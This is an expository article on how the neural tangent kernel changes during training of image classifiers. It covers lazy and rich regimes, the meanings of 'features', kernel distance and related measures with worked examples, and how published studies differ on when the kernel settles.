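# How the neural tangent kernel changes during training, and whether a network's features freeze early

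## What is the neural tangent kernel?

The neural tangent kernel (NTK) of a neural network is a function of two inputs that gives how much a small training step on one changes the network's output on the other. In ordinary training of image classifiers, the NTK changes quickly during the first epochs (passes through the training data) and slowly afterwards. Some researchers infer that the network's features are fixed from then on, and that the rest of training fits a linear classifier to them.

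In *Evolution of Neural Tangent Kernels under Benign and Adversarial Training* (2022), Loo, Hasani and colleagues wrote that their measurements of residual networks, a common type of image classifier, suggest that after a few epochs "the underlying feature set is fixed". They were following up experiments by Fort, Dziugaite and colleagues in *Deep learning versus kernel learning* (2020). The inference depends largely on the words "features" and "linear", which have narrower meanings here than a reader might expect.

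### From gradients to a kernel

In machine learning, a kernel is a symmetric function $K(x,x')$ that measures how similar two inputs are and equals the inner product of their feature vectors. A kernel method predicts the value at a new input by adding up contributions from the training examples, each weighted by its similarity to the new input. In most kernel methods a person chooses the feature vectors, but those of the neural tangent kernel (NTK) come from the network.

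Take a network with a single output $f(x;w)$, where $w$ is the list of all its weights. The gradient $\nabla_w f(x;w)$ is a vector with one entry per weight, and each entry is the rate at which the output on $x$ changes as that weight changes. (This is the gradient of the output, not of the loss, so no label enters into it.) These gradients are the tangent features of $x$. The empirical NTK is their inner product:

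$$K(x,x') = \nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot\nabla_w f(x';w).$$

For $n$ training examples the kernel is an $n\times n$ matrix. An entry is large when the network's outputs on two examples are sensitive to the same weights in the same direction. *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models* (Lee, Xiao and colleagues, 2019) calls the kernel "empirical" because in a network of finite width it depends on the random draw of the initial weights. It also depends on how training has changed those weights.

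### A network with two weights

The smallest network whose kernel moves is $f(x)=a\cdot b\cdot x$, with one input, one hidden unit that computes $bx$, and an output weight $a$. The derivative of the output with respect to $a$ is $bx$, and with respect to $b$ it is $ax$. So

$$K(x,x') = (a^2+b^2)\,x\,x'.$$

At $a=1$, $b=2$ the network computes $2x$ and its kernel is $5xx'$. Suppose we train it on one example, $x=1$ with target 3. The output is 2, so the error is $-1$, and a gradient step with learning rate 0.1 on half the squared error moves the weights to $a=1.2$, $b=2.1$. The kernel is now $5.85xx'$.

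The old kernel predicts that this step will raise the output by $0.1\times5\times1=0.5$, close to the true rise of 0.52. The remaining 0.02 comes from the two weights changing together, which a first-order calculation leaves out.

The one-weight model $f(x)=cx$ can represent exactly the same functions, but its kernel is $xx'$ for every value of $c$. Whether a kernel changes during training therefore depends on how the weights enter the function, not only on which functions the network can compute.

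In the $abx$ network only the overall size of the kernel changes, which has the same effect as changing the learning rate. With more than one input dimension the kernel can change shape as well. Kunin, Raventós and colleagues (2024), in *Get rich quick*, study the model $f(x)=a\,(w\cdot x)$, where $w$ is now a vector of first-layer weights. When all weights share one learning rate, its kernel is

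$$K(x,x') = a^2\,(x\cdot x') + (w\cdot x)(w\cdot x').$$

The second term is larger for inputs that lie along $w$. If $a=1$ and $w$ turns from the first coordinate axis to the second, a training step on an input along the first axis goes from moving that input's output by 2 units per unit of error to moving it by 1. For an input along the second axis, the movement rises from 1 to 2. Training that turns $w$ towards the direction that matters for the task therefore makes the network learn faster along that direction. This is the simplest case of training data shaping the kernel.

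### How the kernel drives training

Let training follow gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Write $r_i$ for the residual on example $i$, meaning the derivative of the loss with respect to the output on that example. For half the squared error, the residual is the prediction minus the target. The weights move as

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\sum_i r_i\,\nabla_w f(x_i;w).$$

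By the chain rule, the output on any input $x$ changes at the rate $\nabla_w f(x;w)\cdot dw/dt$. Substituting the first expression into the second gives

$$\frac{df(x)}{dt} = -\sum_i K(x,x_i)\,r_i,$$

or, for all the training examples at once, $df/dt=-K\,r$. Every training example pushes the prediction at $x$ in proportion to its own error and to its kernel value with $x$. Nothing here assumes that the network is wide or that the kernel is constant: at each instant the equation is exact. Real training takes finite steps on small batches, so there it holds only to first order, as the 0.02 above shows.

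Suppose now that $K$ stops changing at some checkpoint with weights $w_0$. Build a second model by keeping the checkpoint's predictions and its tangent features and letting the weights vary:

$$f_{\text{lin}}(x;w) = f(x;w_0) + \nabla_w f(x;w_0)\cdot(w-w_0).$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion of the network around the checkpoint. It is linear in the weights, so its gradient, and hence its kernel, never changes. Both models start from the same predictions and obey the same equation with the same $K$, so their predictions continue to agree. As Fort and colleagues note, if the kernel is constant after some time, training from then on is equivalent to training the network linearized at that time. For the two to agree on test images as well, the kernel values between test and training images must also stay constant. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020) prove in *On the linearity of large non-linear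 models* that a tangent kernel is the same at all weights if and only if the model is linear in its weights.

With a constant kernel and squared loss, the equation has an exact solution. The component of the residual vector along each eigenvector of $K$ shrinks as $e^{-\lambda t}$, where $\lambda$ is the corresponding eigenvalue. After one unit of time, a component with eigenvalue 10 has almost vanished, while one with eigenvalue 0.1 still has 90% of its size. The kernel therefore determines which patterns in the labels the model fits quickly, which it fits slowly, and which it never fits because their eigenvalue is zero.

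### Why the kernel is constant in very wide networks

Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler (2018) named the kernel and proved the first theorems about it in *Neural Tangent Kernel*. They showed that as the hidden layers of a fully connected network grow wider, under a particular scaling of the weights, the random kernel at initialization approaches a fixed limit. This limit, the infinite-width NTK, depends on the depth, the activation function and the variance of the initial weights. They also proved that the kernel stays at this limit throughout training, so the labels do not affect it.

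Liu and colleagues explain the constancy with a one-hidden-layer network of $m$ units,

$$f(x) = \frac{1}{\sqrt m}\sum_{i=1}^m v_i\,\sigma(u_i x),$$

where $\sigma$ is a smooth activation function, the output weights $v_i$ are fixed at $+1$ or $-1$, and training adjusts the $u_i$. Each entry of the gradient has size about $1/\sqrt m$, and there are $m$ of them, so the squared length of the gradient stays of order one however wide the network is. The second derivatives behave differently. Each $u_i$ appears in only one term of the sum, so the matrix of second derivatives is diagonal, and its norm is just its largest entry, of order $1/\sqrt m$. The weight vector as a whole travels a distance that does not shrink with width. The gradient can change by at most that distance times the norm of the second derivatives, and so its change falls as $1/\sqrt m$. At 10,000 units this bound is a tenth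 of what it is at 100.

This result does not hold for every wide network. Liu and colleagues show that the kernel keeps changing during training if the output has a nonlinear activation or one middle layer is narrow, however wide the other layers are. Practical networks are also far from infinitely wide, so how much their kernels change has to be measured.

### Lazy and rich training

Training is called lazy when the tangent features stay nearly fixed. The term comes from Chizat, Oyallon and Bach (2018), who argued in *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* that large width is only one way to cause it. Multiplying the output of almost any smooth model by a large constant also makes training lazy, provided the output is zero at the start. The weights then need to move only a tiny distance to fit the data, so the gradients barely change.

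The two-weight network also has a lazy version. Gradient flow on $abx$ never changes the difference $b^2-a^2$, a special case of a conservation law that Kunin and colleagues use. If training starts from $a=1$, $b=2$ and continues until the network computes $3x$, the factor in front of the kernel rises from 5 to about 6.7. Starting instead from $a=0.02$, $b=100$ gives the same initial function, $2x$, and the same final one, but the factor stays at 10,000 to within one part in ten million. Nearly all of the learning happens in $a$, while $b$ barely moves.

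In the rich regime, by contrast, the tangent features change substantially during training. *Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues, 2020) showed that the regime can determine which solution training finds. In a simple regression model with more unknowns than examples, large initial weights led to the solution with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as a fixed kernel would. Very small initial weights led towards the solution with the smallest sum of absolute values, which tends to be sparse, a bias that no fixed kernel has. When the true solution is sparse, training in the rich regime needs far fewer examples.

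Chizat and colleagues also found that convolutional networks, the standard design for image tasks at the time, performed worse when pushed into the lazy regime. This is a strong reason to doubt that ordinary networks are lazy from the start. The claim about early settling is consistent with this, because it describes a rich phase followed by a lazy one, in which the network is linear around a checkpoint several epochs into training. Kunin and colleagues stress that the two regimes are ends of a spectrum, and they place a training run on it by how far its kernel has moved.

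### Three meanings of "features"

*Tangent features* have one entry per weight. For ResNet-18, the residual network that Loo and colleagues trained, that means about 11 million entries for each image and each class.

*Hidden activations* are the outputs of the units inside the network, and are what most practitioners mean by features. The last hidden layer of ResNet-18 has 512 of them. Some papers use hidden activations to define the lazy regime. *Learning richness modulates equality reasoning in neural networks* (2025) describes this regime as one in which hidden representations change vanishingly little, whereas *From Lazy to Rich* (2024) defines it by a constant NTK.

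The derivative of the output with respect to a last-layer weight is the activation that weight multiplies, so the last hidden layer's activations are one block of the tangent features. The earlier weights supply the rest. But either the kernel or the activations can change without the other. In the $abx$ network, raising $a$ from 1 to 3 with $b$ fixed at 2 changes the kernel from $5xx'$ to $13xx'$ but leaves the hidden activation $bx$ unchanged. Swapping the original weights, so that $a=2$ and $b=1$, halves the hidden activation but leaves the function and the kernel unchanged.

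The swap also shows that a constant kernel fixes the inner products between tangent features but still lets the feature vectors rotate together. The network's predictions depend only on the inner products.

The definition of the NTK doesn't refer to *interpretable concepts*, which are properties that a person could name, such as fur or a wheel. Loo and colleagues looked for visible patterns in the kernel's eigenvectors. They found them after adversarial training, in which the network learns from images altered to fool it, but not after ordinary training, although the kernel had settled in both cases.

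The neural tangent kernel describes a network's tangent features, so a frozen kernel doesn't directly show that the hidden activations have stopped changing, let alone that the network has finished forming concepts.

In the claim about the NTK, "linear classification" means training a model that is linear in all of the network's weights, about 11 million for a ResNet-18 with ten classes. Every layer continues to learn, but the effect of each weight on the output stays fixed at its value at the checkpoint. The model is still highly nonlinear in the image. This differs from a common experiment that freezes the hidden layers and retrains only the last one, which fits about 5,000 weights. Lee and colleagues make the same distinction in theory, where training only the last layer and training every layer lead to different kernels.

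### Networks with several outputs

A classifier has one output per class, and each output has its own gradient. The kernel then has a block for every pair of classes $c$ and $c'$:

$$K_{c,c'}(x,x') = \nabla_w f^c(x)\cdot\nabla_w f^{c'}(x').$$

The diagonal blocks, with $c=c'$, describe how errors on a class affect the same class's output on other images, and the off-diagonal blocks describe how they affect the outputs for other classes. In the infinite-width limit of Jacot and colleagues, the off-diagonal blocks are zero and the diagonal blocks are all equal, so one $n\times n$ matrix describes the whole kernel. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) reports that for most practical networks the class-by-class structure is very far from diagonal. The diagonal blocks also differ from one another in finite networks. Shan and Bordelon (2021), in *A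 Theory of Neural Tangent Kernel Alignment and Its Influence on Training*, found that each output's block comes to match that output's own labels, an effect they call kernel specialization.

The full object is expensive. Loo and colleagues computed kernels on 500 training images. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, the full kernel on 500 images is a matrix of 5,000 by 5,000. For CIFAR-100, with a hundred classes, it has 2.5 billion entries. So for most of their measurements they used the trace kernel, the average of the diagonal blocks:

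$$\bar K = \frac1C\sum_{c=1}^{C} K_{c,c},$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. This is a single 500 by 500 matrix whatever the number of classes. The saving has a price, because the average discards the off-diagonal blocks and any differences between classes. If two classes exchanged their blocks during training, each output would learn differently from before, and the trace kernel would show no change at all.

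## How is change in the kernel measured?

To find out how far a kernel has moved, researchers compute it on the same inputs at several checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) and compare the matrices. The usual comparison is the kernel distance, which Fort and colleagues introduced. For kernel matrices $K_1$ and $K_2$ it is

$$S(K_1,K_2) = 1-\frac{\mathrm{Tr}(K_1^\top K_2)}{\|K_1\|_F\,\|K_2\|_F}.$$

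The trace in the numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries. The Frobenius norm $\|K\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The fraction is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two matrices, each treated as one long vector. A kernel matrix has no negative eigenvalues, so this cosine lies between 0 and 1, and so does the distance.

Two other quantities follow from it. Kernel velocity is the distance between nearby checkpoints divided by the time $h$ between them, and the distance to the final kernel compares each checkpoint with the end of the run, at time $T$:

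$$v(t)=\frac{S(K_t,K_{t+h})}{h},\qquad D(t)=S(K_t,K_T).$$

### The procedure

1. Choose a set of inputs and keep it for the whole run. In their set of 500, Loo and colleagues included the same number from each class.
2. At each checkpoint, compute the gradient of every output on every input with respect to all the weights. Each gradient takes one backward pass through the network, so 500 images and ten classes take 5,000 passes.
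3. Take inner products of the gradients to form the matrix. Fort and colleagues kept the blocks for all pairs of classes, while Loo and colleagues mostly used the trace kernel.
4. Compute the distance between checkpoints. Fort and colleagues spaced theirs 0.4 epochs apart, far enough "to capture appreciable change", and Loo and colleagues compared neighbouring epochs.

For networks with batch normalization, measuring the kernel also requires deciding how to treat the running averages over the data that are used to rescale activations. These averages affect the gradients, so the tangent features can change even when the weights don't. Loo and colleagues froze the averages when they switched to linearized training.

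### Worked examples

Take two inputs whose tangent features are perpendicular and of length one. Their kernel is the identity matrix. Suppose that after some training the kernel is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so that a step on one input now moves the other by half as much. The matching entries multiply and add up to 2, and the norms are $\sqrt2$ and $\sqrt{2.5}$. The distance is $1-2/\sqrt5\approx0.106$.

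Multiplying either matrix by 10 leaves the kernel distance unchanged, because the factor cancels. The distance is therefore zero if and only if the kernels are equal up to scale, though Loo and colleagues leave out the qualification about scale. The kernel of the two-weight network $abx$ is always a multiple of $xx'$, so its kernel distance stays at zero however much it trains. For the model $a\,(w\cdot x)$, the distance can be positive. When $w$ turns from the first axis to the second, the kernel matrix for two inputs, one along each axis, goes from $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, a distance of 0.2.

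The distance between $\mathrm{diag}(100,1,0)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(100,0,1)$ is about 0.0001, even though one feature direction has replaced another. With the first kernel, the network can learn the second input but never the third, and with the other kernel it's the reverse. The distance is small because it weights each direction by the square of its eigenvalue, which is 10,000 for the shared direction and 1 for the two that differ.

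The error that remains after a few epochs tends to lie along the kernel's eigenvectors with small eigenvalues, which training fits last. The rest of training depends on these directions, but the kernel distance is least sensitive to them, so a small distance may not show that features have frozen.

The same weakness affects centred kernel alignment (CKA), a popular score for comparing hidden activations. CKA is the same cosine, computed after subtracting row and column means from each matrix. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) proves that CKA depends quadratically on the variance of the component that changes. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (2021) deleted directions from the last-layer activations of the language model BERT, starting with those of least variance. CKA detected the damage only after 97% of the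 directions had been deleted. By then, the accuracy of a classifier trained on the activations had fallen from 80% to 63%, where chance is 50%. In a similar test on ResNet-18 and CIFAR-10, *Normalized Space Alignment* (2024) found that CKA detected the damage only after 99% had been deleted.

Those tests used activations. The ResNet-18 test counted a change as detectable only if it was larger than the difference between networks started from different random weights. Comparing two checkpoints from the same run can detect smaller changes, but it involves the same squaring.

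Another weakness of Fort and colleagues' kernel distance is that, unlike CKA, it doesn't subtract the means. If all inputs share a large common component in their tangent features, that component adds the same large number to every entry of the kernel, which can hide differences between kernels. For instance, adding 10 to every entry of both matrices in the first example cuts their distance from 0.106 to about 0.0003.

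### Why velocities depend on the spacing of checkpoints

Let $\hat K=K/\|K\|_F$ be the kernel rescaled to norm one. Expanding the square shows that

$$S(K_1,K_2)=\tfrac12\,\|\hat K_1-\hat K_2\|_F^2.$$

If $\hat K$ moves along a smooth path, then over a short gap $h$ it changes by about $h\,\hat K'$, where $\hat K'$ is its rate of change. The distance is therefore about $\tfrac12h^2\|\hat K'\|_F^2$, and dividing by $h$ gives

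$$v\approx\tfrac12\,h\,\|\hat K'\|_F^2.$$

The measured velocity shrinks in proportion to the spacing between checkpoints. If the kernel turns steadily by 0.1 radians per epoch, checkpoints one epoch apart give a velocity of 0.0050, and checkpoints 0.4 epochs apart give 0.0020. Loo and colleagues describe the velocity as a derivative, $dS/dt$, which they approximate by a finite difference, but on a smooth path the true derivative at zero gap is zero.

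If the kernel instead moves in a random walk of many small independent steps, as noise from random batches might cause, the expected squared displacement grows in proportion to $h$. The distance then also grows in proportion to $h$, so the velocity doesn't depend on the spacing.

Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Cone Effect in the Learning Dynamics*, tried several spacings between checkpoints on the same runs. Later in training, the distance between adjacent checkpoints had the same upper bound whatever the spacing, as one would expect if the kernel kept moving inside a confined region. The velocity therefore falls as the spacing grows.

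Velocities from papers with different checkpoint spacings can be compared only if one knows which kind of path the kernel took. Even within one run, velocity on a smooth path is proportional to the square of the kernel's speed, so a tenfold drop in velocity means the kernel has slowed by a factor of about 3.2.

The kernel can also change a lot in total while its velocity stays small. If it turns by 0.02 radians per epoch in a constant direction, the kernels at neighbouring epochs are 0.0002 apart. After 70 epochs the kernel has turned by 1.4 radians and its distance from the starting point is 0.83, although the 70 distances between neighbouring epochs add up to only 0.014.

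Using the angle avoids these problems. *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) shows that CKA isn't a true metric but its arccosine is, and *Neural Networks as Paths through the Space of Representations* (2022) uses the fact that this angle is the length of an arc on a sphere. The kernel distance $S$ can also be converted to an angle, $\arccos(1-S)$. Dividing this angle by the gap gives 0.1 radians per epoch in the steady example, at either spacing.

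### Reading the distance to the final kernel

The distance to the final kernel is always zero at the end of a run, because the final kernel is being compared with itself. The curve also flattens as it approaches zero, whether or not the kernel has slowed down. Suppose the kernel turns at a constant 0.01 radians per epoch for 100 epochs. Its distance to the final kernel is 0.46 at the start, 0.12 at epoch 50 and 0.045 at epoch 70, which looks like convergence even though the speed is constant. If the run continued at the same speed to epoch 200, the distance at epoch 70 would be 0.73.

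Researchers need to measure the kernel's distance from more than one point in training to tell whether it is settling or drifting steadily. Fort and colleagues plotted the distances between the kernels at all pairs of times in a run. Zhou and colleagues measured distances from checkpoints at iterations 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000.

### Complementary measures

The trace of the kernel is the sum of its diagonal entries, which are the squared lengths of the tangent features. It measures the kernel's overall scale, which the distance leaves out. *Beyond Scaling Curves* (Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues, 2025) factors the kernel into its trace and a matrix of trace one, and tracks the two separately on test images. A larger trace makes the outputs move further per step, but Shan and Bordelon showed that scale alone doesn't explain how fast a network learns. They trained a small network to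 tell odd from even handwritten digits, then simulated training with the initial kernel scaled up to the final kernel's norm. The scaled kernel still learned more slowly than the network.

**Effective rank.** Divide each eigenvalue by their sum to get fractions $p_i=\lambda_i/\sum_j\lambda_j$. The effective rank is

$$\mathrm{erank}(K)=\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\log p_i\Big).$$

The kernel's effective rank measures how evenly its eigenvalues are distributed, regardless of the directions of its eigenvectors. It equals 1 when only one eigenvalue is nonzero and the number of inputs when all eigenvalues are equal.

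**Kernel-target alignment.** For a vector of labels $y$, this is the cosine between the kernel and the matrix $yy^\top$:

$$A(K,y)=\frac{y^\top K\,y}{\|K\|_F\,\|y\|^2}.$$

When the labels are $+1$ and $-1$, the numerator is the sum of the kernel entries for pairs in the same class minus the sum for pairs in different classes. Unlike the kernel distance, alignment shows whether a change suits the task. In the first worked example, changing the kernel from the identity to the other matrix raises the alignment from 0.71 to 0.95 if the two inputs have the same label. If they have opposite labels, the same change lowers it to 0.32.

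Jiang, Cohen and Li (2025), in *Understanding the Evolution of the Neural Tangent Kernel*, also measure the share of the labels that lies along each eigenvector $u_k$, given by $(y^\top u_k)^2/\|y\|^2$. These shares add up to 1. Their results also show why the spacing of checkpoints matters when measuring alignment. In a small network trained on all its data at every step, alignment rose by 0.029 between steps 96 and 102, then fell by 0.021 between steps 102 and 117. Checkpoints at steps 96 and 117 alone would have shown a rise of only 0.008.

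The table applies these measures to the worked examples. The target is 1 on the last input and 0 on the others.

| Change in the kernel | Distance | Trace | Effective rank | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identity to $\begin{pmatrix}1&0.5\\0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$ | 0.106 | 2 → 2 | 2 → 1.75 | 0.71 → 0.63 |
| Identity to 10 × identity | 0 | 2 → 20 | 2 → 2 | 0.71 → 0.71 |
| $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$ | 0.2 | 3 → 3 | 1.89 → 1.89 | 0.45 → 0.89 |
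| $\mathrm{diag}(100,1,0)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(100,0,1)$ | 0.0001 | 101 → 101 | 1.06 → 1.06 | 0 → 0.01 |

In the last row, all four measures barely change. The share of the target along each eigenvector does reveal the change in the kernel, because the whole target lies along an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0 before the change and along one with eigenvalue 1 after it.

**Class specialization.** This puts a number on kernel specialization. Write $y_d$ for the vector that is 1 on images of class $d$ and 0 elsewhere. Shan and Bordelon define

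$$\mathrm{KSM}(c,d)=\frac{A(K_{c,c},\,y_d)}{\frac1C\sum_{d'}A(K_{d',d'},\,y_d)}.$$

Loo and colleagues average the entries with $c=d$. The average is 1 if all the blocks are identical, and it rises towards the number of classes as each output's block aligns only with its own labels.

Unlike the trace kernel, this measure changes when two outputs swap their blocks. For example, with one image from each of two classes, $K_{1,1}=\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and $K_{2,2}=\mathrm{diag}(1,2)$, the mean specialization is 1.33. It falls to 0.67 if the outputs swap blocks. Loo and colleagues calculated specialization only for CIFAR-10, because the hundred class blocks of CIFAR-100 required too much computation.

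### Computing the kernel in practice

Researchers measure the kernel on subsets of the data because the full kernel takes too much memory. For CIFAR-10 it takes over 1.8 terabytes, according to *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation to the Empirical Neural Tangent Kernel*. Even with 500 images, the 5,000 gradients of a ResNet-18 contain 55 billion numbers, or 220 gigabytes in single precision. In practice, researchers compute the kernel one layer at a time, adding each layer's inner products to the matrix and then discarding that layer's gradients.

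Novak, Sohl-Dickstein and Schoenholz (2022), in *Fast Finite Width Neural Tangent Kernel*, worked out how much computation the kernel requires in general. With $N$ inputs, $O$ outputs and $P$ weights, multiplying out the gradients takes time proportional to $N^2O^2P$. They found two ways to avoid this. One obtains the kernel from about $N^2O$ passes through the network without multiplying the gradients together, which suits small $N$ and large $O$.

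The other uses the structure of the gradients. If a layer multiplies its input $x$ by a square matrix of weights, the gradient for that layer is an outer product $g\,x^\top$, where $g$ is the signal that arrives at the layer in the backward pass. The inner product of two such gradients is

$$\langle g_1x_1^\top,\;g_2x_2^\top\rangle=(g_1\cdot g_2)(x_1\cdot x_2).$$

For a layer of width 512, this takes about 1,000 multiplications instead of 262,000. Novak and colleagues computed the kernel on pairs of images from ImageNet, a large image dataset, for all thousand classes. They released the code in the Neural Tangents library.

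Replacing the network's outputs with a single number makes the kernel faster to compute. *A Fast, Well-Founded Approximation* uses the sum of the $C$ outputs divided by $\sqrt C$, which needs one backward pass per image instead of one per class. At initialization, the relative error falls as one over the square root of the width, but the theorem behind this result doesn't cover trained networks. In experiments on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, predictions from the approximate and full kernels became closer during training. *Mining Useful General Data for Low-Resource Domain Adaptation* (2025) extends the approximation to large language models.

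The shortcut of using the kernel of the summed outputs has a drawback for classifiers. The usual classification loss depends only on the differences between outputs, so the residuals on each image sum to zero over the classes, and the loss never pushes directly on the sum. When the kernel's blocks for different classes are related, as they are in trained networks, the kernel of the sum can change differently from the kernel that drives training.

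Other studies reduce the computation in other ways. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) uses only the last layer's part of the kernel, which leaves out the gradients for all earlier weights. *Nonparametric Teaching of Attention Learners* (2026) tracks a vision transformer's kernel on ten images, using the Frobenius norm of its difference from a reference kernel. Unlike the kernel distance, this norm is also sensitive to changes in the kernel's scale.

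### Are a few hundred inputs enough?

*Centered Kernel Distance* (Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the estimation error of an unnormalized relative of CKA. The bound shrinks as the number of inputs grows, at a rate that doesn't depend on the inputs' dimension, so the high dimension of images is not an obstacle in itself.

Bias is a bigger worry. The diagonal of a kernel matrix compares each input with itself, and these entries are large and positive in every kernel, so they push any two kernels towards looking alike. They make up one entry in 500 of a 500-image matrix but only one in 50,000 of the full CIFAR-10 matrix. Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, give an approximation for unrelated random data. For two independent sets of $P$ random features on $n$ inputs,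 it implies a distance of about

$$\frac{n+1}{P+n+1}.$$

The kernel distance between two unrelated sets of 400 random features is 0.03 on 10 inputs, 0.56 on 500 and 0.99 on 50,000. With 11 million features in each set and 500 inputs, it is 0.00005. This last figure is an extreme case, because real tangent features are far from random and a few directions carry most of their variation. Still, it shows that a small distance on a small sample can come from the diagonal of the kernel matrix alone.

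Setting the diagonal to zero removes most of the problem, and Murphy and colleagues found that corrected scores were zero for unrelated data. Xiong and colleagues prove that no estimator of CKA can be completely unbiased. *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features* (2025) shows that when the features are sampled as well as the inputs, a common corrected estimator can make the opposite error and score perfectly aligned representations as very dissimilar. Anyone who saves memory by keeping gradients for only a random subset of the weights runs this risk.

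Xiong and colleagues recommend estimating the uncertainty by resampling the inputs, but warn that this becomes unreliable when the true distance is close to zero. This is the case for neighbouring checkpoints late in training. Five hundred images should be enough to detect the large changes of the first epochs, but a late distance of 0.001 needs to be checked on separate sets of images before it is treated as zero. For CIFAR-100, 500 images is only five per class.

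## How quickly does the kernel settle in standard training?

In image classifiers trained on small photographs, the kernel stops changing rapidly within the first few epochs, and in one network it did so within a few hundred training steps. Published figures for when the kernel "settles" range from under 1% to about 30% of the way through training, largely because researchers use the word for different events.

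*Truth or Backpropaganda?* (2019) was an early paper to report that most of the kernel's change came in the very first epochs. In those epochs, the kernel's norm rose steeply while its correlation with the initial kernel changed much less, so most of the early change was in scale. Later work also found a fast early phase using the kernel distance, which ignores scale, so that work detected a change in the kernel's shape.

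### The measurements

Fort and colleagues trained ResNet-20, a small residual network with about 270,000 weights, for 160 epochs on CIFAR-10 and 200 epochs on CIFAR-100. The kernel velocity dropped steeply for two to three epochs, then levelled off at a low value above zero, so the kernel kept changing. They found the same pattern, with the slowdown at about epoch 5, in a wider residual network, in ResNet-20 without batch normalization and in a plain six-layer convolutional network.

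The learning rate schedule could explain part of this pattern. Both ResNet-20 runs cut the learning rate tenfold at set epochs, starting at epoch 80 on CIFAR-10 and epoch 60 on CIFAR-100. After a cut, the weights move about a tenth as far per step. On a smooth path, the measured velocity is proportional to the square of the kernel's speed, so it could fall a hundredfold from one cut alone. The cuts came too late to explain the slowdown at epoch 3, but they could explain why the kernel stays slow for the rest of the run.

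Fort and colleagues therefore retrained ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 at a constant learning rate. The kernel still changed very fast at first and then drifted at a constant slow velocity. Their six-layer network is a second check, because they trained it for 100 epochs with a different optimizer, Adam, and never cut its learning rate.

Loo and colleagues trained the much larger ResNet-18 on the same two datasets for 100 epochs, three times in each setting. They plotted the kernel's velocity and its distance to the final kernel, and concluded that it comes close to its final state within 30 epochs. A few lines later they give epoch 40 for the same curve, so these estimates, read from a plot by eye, are rough. The kernel could still change after it settled. When they switched some networks to adversarial training at epoch 50, the velocity spiked slightly and the kernel changed into a different one.

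The shortest estimate comes from Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks*, a longer version of their workshop paper on the cone effect. They trained two networks on CIFAR-10 for 160 epochs and computed the kernel distance between every pair of checkpoints in a run. For ResNet-20, the pattern of distances changed somewhere between iterations 100 and 500 (an iteration is one step on one batch of images). For VGG-16, an older convolutional design with about 15 million weights, they used the weights to locate a turning point, the moment when the weight vector changes direction most, and found it near iteration 2,500. They also found that the kernel's transition lines up with turning points of this kind.

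The table converts iterations into epochs using 391 iterations per epoch, the figure for CIFAR-10 with the usual batch size of 128.

| Study | Network and data | Length of run (epochs) | Inputs in the kernel | Checkpoint spacing | What counts as settled | When (epochs) | Share of run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fort and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 160 and 200 | not reported | 0.4 epochs | velocity stops falling | 2–3 | 1–2% |
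| Loo and colleagues | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 | 100 | 500 | 1 epoch | kernel is close to the final one | about 30 | 30% |
| Zhou and colleagues | VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 160 | not reported | several | turning point in the weights, matched by the kernel | about 6 | 4% |
| Zhou and colleagues | ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 160 | not reported | several | turning point in the weights, matched by the kernel | 0.3–1.3 | 0.2–0.8% |

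Not every run has two phases. In the workshop paper, Zhou and colleagues report a run in which the kernel kept changing throughout training with no clear break, and they don't settle why.

### Why "early" can mean 1% or 30%

Most of the gap between Fort and colleagues' figure and Loo and colleagues' comes from the choice of curve. Suppose a kernel turns by 1 radian during the first 3 epochs and then by 0.005 radians per epoch, always in the same direction, until epoch 100. Its velocity levels off at epoch 3, so by Fort and colleagues' criterion it has settled after 3% of the run. But it still has 0.485 radians left to turn, and its distance to the final kernel is 0.115. That distance falls below 0.05 at about epoch 36.

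Nothing happens at epoch 36, and if the run continued to epoch 200, the kernel would "settle" at epoch 136. Loo and colleagues' 30 epochs are therefore compatible with a fast phase of two or three epochs followed by a long drift, and the number depends partly on their stopping at epoch 100.

Checkpoint spacing limits how precisely each study could time the fast phase. A fast phase that ends within 0.3 to 1.3 epochs, as in Zhou and colleagues' ResNet-20, falls almost entirely inside Loo and colleagues' first interval. Fort and colleagues' spacing of 0.4 epochs, or 156 iterations, would give at most three or four measurements during it. Fort and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues trained the same architecture on the same data with the same initial learning rate, momentum and weight decay, but their timings still differ by a factor of two or more. Part of that difference may come from checkpoint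 spacing, and part from comparing a velocity curve with a map of pairwise distances.

How quickly the kernel settles also depends on the network. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, VGG-16 took 5 to 25 times as many iterations as ResNet-20 to reach its turning point. Networks also differ in how far the kernel moves in total. *Deviations from the NTK Regime in CNNs under Joint Depth-Width Scaling* (2026) measured the kernel on 256 images before and after training and found that it rotates further in convolutional networks that are deep relative to their width. Some of these networks had kernels that barely varied between random initializations but still rotated substantially during training.

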